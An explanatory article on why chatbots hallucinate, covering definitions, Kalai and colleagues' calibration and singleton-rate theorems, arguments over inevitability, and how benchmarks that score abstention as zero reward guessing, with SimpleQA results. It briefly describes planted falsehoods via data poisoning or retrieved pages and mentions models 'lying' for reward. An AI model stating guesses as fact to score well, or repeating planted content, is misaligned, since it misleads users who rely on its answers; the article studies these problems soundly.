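# Hallucinated answers from chatbots: why they happen, why people believe them, and how they differ from poisoned training data

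## What a hallucinated answer is and where a false answer can come from

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each of these runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text with billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" in its post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) mention invented legal precedents, untrue facts in news articles and a risk to life in fields such as radiology.

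*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test from May 2025, in which three chatbots were asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist and the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of them had the title or the year right (it was 2001), and none declined to answer. This kind of error is hard to catch because all three titles are plausible for a computer science thesis.

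### How a chatbot produces an answer

Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word DEEPSEEK, for example, might become D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

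P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A chatbot can generate an answer word by word without checking a record of facts. Kalai and his co-authors trace hallucinations to what a model learns when developers fit it to a large body of language. They don't blame the word-by-word procedure itself, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

The program usually picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug Sotorasib, which targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. When asked for the target several times in identical words, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. If a model gave these answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent (invented figures), it would name the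 wrong protein about three times in ten. Kalai's group asked one DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, and the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers show the model a very large body of text and adjust its numbers so that it predicts each next word better. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution of such language from them. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern lets them predict a stranger's birthday. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to turn the pretrained model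 into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. This stage could also teach the model to decline to answer when it lacks the fact (abstention).

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the prompt with the user's question before the model answers. The answer can then draw on pages that were never in the training data, and it can repeat their errors as well as their facts. The three chatbots in the dissertation test did not search the web, so each title came from the trained model alone.

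### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

Kalai and colleagues also asked a DeepSeek model how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. A reader can refute these answers by counting the single D in the question, but has to check a library catalogue to expose a false dissertation title, because nothing in the question contradicts it.

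The two kinds of error need different fixes. Tokens contribute to the miscount because the model receives EEP as one unit rather than three letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells the word letter by letter and reliably arrives at 1. Writing out steps cannot recover a dissertation title that the model never learned.

Models often make statements that the prompt doesn't support, even when it contains everything they need. For *HALoGEN*, a set of tests for hallucination, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better models of the time, including GPT-4. In 83 per cent, the model had mishandled the source text, for instance by attributing an action to the wrong person. The other 17 per cent added information from outside the text.

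Researchers call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the world, but the meaning of "extrinsic" has varied. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination was a statement that nobody could verify from the source document, and it might well be true. In *HalluLens*, another set of tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the term for a statement inconsistent with the training data, while Kalai's group include statements that contradict external reality.

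Sometimes a prompt contradicts the facts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarisation would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, but those who study general question answering would not, because it is true.

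Their solution is to make the standard of truth explicit. Whoever judges an answer must first choose a reference (a source document, a database, the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The judge then breaks the answer *y* to a prompt *x* into its separate claims, C(*y*), and marks each one true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if and only if

there is a claim *c* in C(*y*) for which T(*x*, *c*) = false,

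where T is the marking under the chosen reference and rule. One false claim is enough. An answer that gives Haruki Murakami the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates, since Jon Fosse won it, even if the answer goes on to describe Murakami's novels correctly. A claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown, and "X is likely true" does not count as the claim that X is true.

This definition depends only on whether an answer is false, not on why. Bang and colleagues instead call an answer a hallucination only if it departs from the training data or the prompt. They treat incorrectness as a separate problem, which they call factuality. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. They would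 call it a hallucination if a model described the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. They separate the two problems because they need different fixes. A model that abstains when it lacks knowledge can avoid inventing details about a bookshop, but abstaining does not give it the newer information it needs to answer the Olympics question correctly.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination behind a benchmark determines what the benchmark measures. The training-data definition is awkward for a person judging a single answer, though, because hardly any user can inspect the training data. Also, if someone had deliberately added a falsehood to that data, a model that repeated it would not be hallucinating under this definition.

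A useful definition for chatbot users is that a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact and that nobody intended it to make. Users can check whether a statement is false, and the definition separates hallucinations from false answers caused by deliberate tampering.

### Three origins of a false answer

The false dissertation title could have arisen in several ways, and the user would see the same sentence in each case. The model may have assembled the title from words typical of such titles, or repeated it from a careless biography. Or someone may have published it on many pages in the hope that chatbots would repeat it.

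| Origin | Where the content comes from | Who intended what |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No source: the model made it up | Nobody intended the false statement; the developers wanted a useful answer |
| Copied error | Mistaken text in the training data or in a retrieved page | The writer was addressing human readers and did not set out to mislead a model |
| Planted falsehood | Material that someone inserted in order to produce the false output | The person who inserted it wanted the model to say this; the developers and the user did not |

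Fabrications and copied errors are both hallucinations, but a planted falsehood is not, because someone put it there deliberately. They can plant it in the training data, which is called data poisoning, or in a web page that the chatbot later retrieves.

Ravichander and colleagues tried to trace hallucinations back to the training data, and their results show that the first two categories are not clear-cut in practice. They sorted errors by whether the data contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither, and used the word "fabrication" only for the last group. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the meetings had no visible source. When models gave US senators the wrong university, the right one was commonly in the data. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when its training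 data contains the correct fact. The groups can also overlap, since a large collection of web text may contain both the fact that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya.

The most surprising result was for software packages. Model answers to coding requests often include packages that do not exist in the public index, but between 38 and 72 per cent of these package names, depending on the model, did occur in the text the researchers searched. Some were private modules inside somebody's project and others were obsolete. Often the original text was correct, and the model repeated the name in a context where it was wrong. In such cases the answer is closer to a copied error than to a fabrication, even though the source contained no error. An out-of-date answer, like the one about the Tokyo Olympics, is a similar borderline case.

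These percentages rest on a few dozen package names per model, from models that are now old. Only one of the eight models, OLMo, came with a public record of its training data. For the rest, the researchers searched collections that the developers might have used. Finding a name in the data also does not prove that the model got it from there.

### Lies, confabulation and bullshit

None of the three origins makes the answer a lie. A liar has a view of the truth and says something else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, writes that a lie misrepresents the state of affairs or the speaker's beliefs about it. When a model fabricates a title, it may not contain the correct one at all, so it may have nothing to hold back. A planted falsehood may well involve a liar, but the liar is the person who planted it. A model could in principle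 do something closer to lying. Farquhar's group sets aside, as a separate mechanism, cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and puts the word in quotation marks.

"Hallucination" is an odd name for a chatbot's false answers. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that in psychiatry the word means a vivid perception without an external stimulus, and a chatbot answering a question about a dissertation is not perceiving anything. Critics add that the metaphor encourages people to credit the software with a human mind. Müller's group also cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent definition of the term, and an audit of 103 papers that found its meaning drifting. Farquhar and colleagues defend the word, saying it caught on because it points to something important.

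They nevertheless prefer "confabulation" for a narrower class of answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed (the number that starts the random choice of words) can change them. In medicine, the word describes patients who fill gaps in memory with invented detail without meaning to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it similarly, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them and that conflict when the question is repeated. The term fits the three birthdays well. Farquhar's group deliberately exclude a model that repeats the same misconception every time, because they think it unhelpful to put different mechanisms under one name.

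In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow proposed the term "bullshit" as an alternative to "hallucination", using it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, and they need not be false. The three argue that a language model likewise produces text that looks factual without any concern for whether it is true. They think the word matters because descriptions of a technology shape what the public and policymakers expect of it.

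The proposal has the clear advantage of covering lucky guesses. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and the right answer deserves no more trust than the wrong ones. But in Frankfurt's account the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive his audience about what he is up to, and it is doubtful that a chatbot tries to do anything. In *Correction*, a short erratum to their article, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) repeat that they are not confident that chatbots have intentions at all, though they also discuss ways in which ChatGPT might be understood to have the intentions that bullshit requires. "Hallucination" remains the common word, and it does little harm if readers take it as a label for a kind of output and infer nothing from it about the machine's inner life.

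### Judging an answer

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer first has to check it against the right source, such as the supplied document for a summary or the library catalogue for a dissertation. If the answer is false, the next question is where it came from, because an invented title and one copied from a bad web page call for different corrections. Another is how common such errors are for that kind of question, since models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but more often get an obscure researcher's wrong. It is also useful to ask whether a user without the catalogue would have noticed the error, and what would have made it less likely, perhaps a web search or a model more willing to say "I don't know". The last question is whether somebody planted the answer, which the person can seldom tell from the text alone.

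## Why training on true text still produces false answers

Chatbots repeat some falsehoods from their training text, but a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Pretraining teaches it to predict what people write, and a good guess at what somebody might write is often untrue. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences with the same probabilities will mostly make false claims about what people had for lunch.

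Kalai and colleagues developed this idea into a general theorem in a 2025 preprint. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They compare generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Researchers have studied the second task for decades and understand fairly well why programs fail at it. The theorem shows that the same reasons apply to generating statements.

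### From judging to generating

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible texts a model might produce into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They count "I don't know" as valid and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then define a test called "Is-It-Valid", in which the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each equally likely.

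Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Then, for any model at all,

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training source above it. The inequality is Corollary 1 in the preprint and Theorem 1 in *Nature*.

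The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error, which happens only if the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates each wrongly accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test, which is why the misclassification rate is multiplied by 2.

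The classifier can also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that such texts make up 30 per cent of the training source and therefore 15 per cent of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30 per cent of its probability below the cutoff. Valid texts can receive very little of that probability, because each gets at most 1/|E| and all together get at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to errors, so the model generates errors almost 30 per cent of the time, again about twice the misclassification rate.

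This also explains the two terms that the formula subtracts. The ratio |V|/|E| accounts for valid texts that a model may produce by chance, and it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration term accounts for a model that avoids errors by shifting its probabilities away from those of the training source.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and its misclassification rate is one half. The valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones is 2/364. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent, and the model's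 actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. All of its probability is above the cutoff, on a reply that never appears in the training source if the source always gives the date. This makes δ equal to 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality negative. The theorem therefore allows a model that never errs on unknown birthdays, but such a model must be badly calibrated.

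### Why next-word training leads to calibration

Calibration is a weak requirement. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. The theorem requires even less, a match at only one cutoff. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing about the language.

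In pretraining, developers minimise the average of −log(probability) over the training text. This average, the loss, is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent of the training source lies above the cutoff but only 50 per cent of the model's output does. Multiplying the probability of every text above the cutoff by 1.5, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, brings the model to 60 per cent and lowers the loss. Kalai's group show that δ is exactly how steeply the loss changes with this multiplier. If δ is not zero, some small adjustment would still lower the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum has a δ of zero. This holds for any family of models flexible enough to make that adjustment, at least approximately.

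Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala point out, though, that their theory concerns calibration over whole generated statements, which differs from calibration over four exam options.

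### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays, unlike spelling, give a classifier no pattern to learn. The proof for such arbitrary facts, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on a date that the training text never mentions. The date can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training, and the classifier will on average be wrong about such dates half the time. Apart from correction terms, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, so it is at least the share of questions whose answers were missing from the training text.

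Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them. Take one example out of the training data at random. If its fact appears nowhere else, a model trained on the remaining data would meet it as something new. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once (the singleton rate) therefore estimates how often the next question will concern an unseen fact. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

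hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. This is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in *Nature*, with the same constants. The third term on the right covers bad luck in the sample, and the 35 comes from asking for 99 per cent certainty.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the training examples about birthdays are singletons and that N is 100 million. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 1.46 points. Subtracting both terms from 20 per cent leaves 18.0 per cent before the calibration term.

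| Training examples | Sampling term (percentage points) | Lower bound before δ, at a singleton rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 | Negative, so no information |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

With 1,000 examples the bound is useless, and at this singleton rate it stays negative until N reaches about 330,000. A small sample doesn't allow a firm conclusion from this formula, so the result doesn't mean that models trained on little data are safer.

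The bound is also close to the best anyone could prove. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate in the 100-million example is at most about 20.1 per cent. Adding statements like "I don't know Zdan's birthday" to the training text therefore does not eliminate false answers, because a calibrated model learns how often people abstain and still guesses the rest of the time.

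These results depend on strong simplifications. They assume that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the answers are random and independent of each other. They also assume that the questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data, which Kalai's group admit is unrealistic. The group expect more errors where these conditions fail. The bound weights each question by how often it occurs in that distribution, so 18 per cent isn't the share of all people whose birthdays the model gets wrong. Above all, the figure applies to a pretrained model with a small δ. Post-training can change δ a great deal, so 18 per cent isn't a forecast for ChatGPT or any other finished assistant.

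### How well the singleton rate explains real errors

Consistent with the theory, models rarely invent the capital of a country, because every capital appears many times in the training text. Other facts may appear only once, such as a person's dates in an obituary or details in the minutes of a town meeting. Kalai and Vempala doubt that even a very large collection of text would repeat every fact, partly because developers work hard to remove duplicates, and partly because in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

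The singleton rate does not explain invented references well. Real books and articles usually appear in several places, such as an author's web page, a CV, a publisher's site and other people's bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent them, and suggest limited capacity as a cause, since the same adjustable numbers must store much besides titles. The *Nature* article also attributes the problem to the way a neural network stores such facts, and notes that a plain database built from the same training text would be more reliable.

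In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on small models they could fully control. They took true facts about films from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and repeated some more often than others to vary the singleton rate. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theory allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

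Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They repeated as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples, and this cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent without changing the singleton rate. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This is what one would expect if calibration and rare facts together drive the errors. However, bigram models are much simpler than modern chatbots. They also fine-tuned larger models on biographies, but the exact numerical relationship varied so much between kinds of model that they trust only its direction. Their paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala.

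### Causes other than missing facts

A model can also fail because it is too limited for the task, even if the training text contains everything needed. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK are an example. Kalai's group prove a clearer case with trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it has to give both sentences the same probabilities for the next word, and averaged over the two it is wrong at least half the time. More training text won't help, but a model that can use earlier words solves the problem easily.

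Other questions are too hard for any practical computer. The preprint's example is a request to decrypt a coded message. The computer may be unable to find the correct text, though "I don't know" is a valid reply. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists further problems of this kind, including writing out every string of a given length using two characters. For a length of 30, there are more than a billion strings.

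Unfamiliar questions can also lead to false answers. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly. Questions with a false premise are worse. Kalai and Vempala imagine a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. The honest way to continue would be to admit having no idea, but people seldom do that mid-sentence in print, so a pretrained model gives such a continuation a low probability.

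Ordinary training text also contains mistakes, which models can copy. The theorems deliberately leave these mistakes out to show that clean data would not be enough, and Kalai's group expect real data to make error rates higher. A model trained on text in which many people repeat a misconception learns that the misconception is a likely way to continue the sentence. Kalai and Vempala mention the term "imitative falsehoods" for the results and list outdated text as a related cause.

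If a hundred documents give the same correct birthday, the model is unlikely to fabricate another, but repetition also makes it more likely to copy a myth. A low singleton rate therefore doesn't guarantee true answers, and people can exploit the same weakness by deliberately inserting text into the training data. According to the preprint, post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The *Nature* version omits the preprint's discussion of hard problems, unfamiliar questions and copied errors, apart from briefly acknowledging that falsehoods in the training data can cause hallucinations.

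### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible questions and all the models in a very broad class, at every stage of training. They then define the correct answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. A program could compute these correct answers by running each model and changing its answer, yet every model gets at least one question wrong. A variation of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

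The proof is sound, but it is only loosely related to everyday errors. It defines the correct answers so that the models must get some wrong, and there is no reason to think that facts such as capitals or birthdays behave like that. It also doesn't show how often models err, since infinitely many questions may still be a tiny share of those that people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) summarizes this reply in its title.

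Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the one correct answer, which would include "I don't know". But in their discussion they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They restrict their claim to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also accept that their main theorem does not apply when a system gets outside help, such as a database or a search engine.

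Kalai's group answer with a counterexample. Someone could build a system from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, work out sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would not hallucinate, though few people would want it as their assistant. The two groups do not really contradict each other, because some false answers are unavoidable only when a system has to answer every question.

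Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction against reading their title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", as a claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their result concerns calibrated models and arbitrary facts. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that follow rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will then mostly produce false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few has no way of selecting the true ones. Suppose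 10 per cent of a model's output is unseen statements, and there are a million unseen statements for every fact. By their bound, there is then a 99 per cent probability that at least 9.999 per cent of the output is false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data does not change it as long as the model keeps innovating at the same rate.

The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, since a model that can add may produce a correct sum that nobody has ever written down. The framework also uses an unusual definition of a fact, which is anything the source of the training text might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain therefore counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava's main experiment used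 simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and its judges decided whether each output could pass as a review, not whether it was true. They add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing new statements.

A model can reliably avoid false answers about arbitrary facts only by looking up the answer or declining to give one. A pretrained model declines about as often as writers do in its training text, but developers can change that afterwards. Santosh Vempala, who proved the theorem with Kalai and colleagues, said in a December 2025 talk about it that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. In practice, models tend to score better on developers' tests by guessing than by admitting ignorance.

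## Why later training leaves models guessing instead of declining

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain uses these initials), and none of them declined to answer or asked for context. Developers could have used post-training to teach all three models to say "I don't know". Post-training does reduce hallucinations, but Kalai's group argue that models still guess so often because developers judge them by tests on which guessing is always the better strategy.

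### The arithmetic of guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should answer. The same holds at any level of confidence above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

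In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues formally state that abstaining is never the best strategy when only correct answers earn points, and they call the proof trivial. The test-taker may be unsure which answer the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one of a finite number of plausible answers. At least one of those answers therefore has a better than zero chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies even to a model that can always detect when it lacks the answer. They imagine a model A that never hallucinates and always signals its uncertainty, and a model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B earns every point that A earns, plus a point for each correct guess.

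Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model with a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at

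*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. The formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the *Nature* article. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.

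A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. At a threshold of 0.75, the model from the example would score 0.6 on average for answering and 0.75 for abstaining. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty scores, so both systems always favour the same choice.

Some exams have long penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues prefer this threshold to one of zero but doubt that one threshold suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight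 limit of a lift.

### What the popular tests reward

Kalai's group examined ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from four influential leaderboards, which rank models by score, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields.

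The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that number doesn't measure hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0 per cent confidence in each answer has no calibration error.

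Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention matters more on some of them than on others. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where the model has no missing fact to admit. HELM, one of the four leaderboard projects, also runs hundreds of tests beyond its main list, and on some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. But developers mostly advertise the headline tests. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but a test that gives zero for both of the last two doesn't separate them.

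How the tests shape the models is harder to document. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They think developers choose data, designs and training methods by looking at scores, so a change that prevents many errors but loses a few right answers looks worse. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI, so they presumably know how a developer makes such choices. But their published evidence is about what the scores reward, and it includes no record of a company rejecting a more careful model.

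Kalai and colleagues show that the usual score can rank the less careful of two models higher. They tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Many of the questions are obscure, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers asked each question once on its own and once with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

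| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. If one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. OpenAI's earlier figures for the two models differ somewhat (the GPT-5 model abstained on 52 per cent of questions rather than 63) but also rank o4-mini higher on accuracy.

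The order reverses when the models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty. GPT-5-mini then answers almost everything and comes out slightly ahead. The table shows that telling it to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

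### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state in their instructions how errors and abstentions are scored, an approach they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess on a lenient test and abstain on a strict one, as students do when they know the marking scheme. If the penalty is hidden, the model cannot adjust its caution to each test, and a model that suits a lenient test will do badly on a strict one. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these instructions to the tests that already dominate the leaderboards. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while hundreds of others still reward guessing.

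In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5, Grok 4 from xAI and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether a developer who followed the scores would adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. The safeguard works as follows:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model then reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
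3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it replies "I don't know".

Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The next table gives the results without and with the consistency check. The shares of right and wrong answers are for questions that don't mention the scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at penalties 0 and 1, so rounding may shift them by a point.

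| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score when told that an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed some of every model's right answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty the researchers tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

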